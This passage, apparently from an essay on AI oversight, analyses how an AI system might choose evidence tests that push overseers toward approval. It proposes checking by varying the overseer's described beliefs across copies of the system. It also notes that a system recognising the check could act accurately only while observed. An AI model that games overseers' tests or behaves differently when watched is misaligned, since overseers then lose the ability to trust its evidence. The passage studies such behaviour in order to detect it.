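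These drawbacks are much smaller if the rule applies only to AI systems that work for the overseers, because those systems have no legitimate reason to favor approval. A system that openly represents an applicant could still argue the applicant's case, as long as someone else chooses the tests that count or can respond to its evidence.

Enforcers would still have to work out why the system chose a test. One clue is how its choice changes with the overseer's beliefs. A sender who wants approval chooses a test that passes as many harmful proposals as the overseer's prior allows. If she approves proposals that are at least 50% likely to be beneficial, the test passes 25% of harmful proposals when her prior is 20%, 43% when it is 30%, and 67% when it is 40%. A system that cares only about accuracy would choose the perfect test each time, if that test were free. Enforcers can give copies of an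 AI system the same proposal with different descriptions of the overseer and compare the tests they choose, which they could hardly do with a human adviser.

This check isn't conclusive. An honest system told to stop testing once the evidence is good enough for approval might produce a similar pattern, and a system that recognized the check could choose accurate tests until the check ended.
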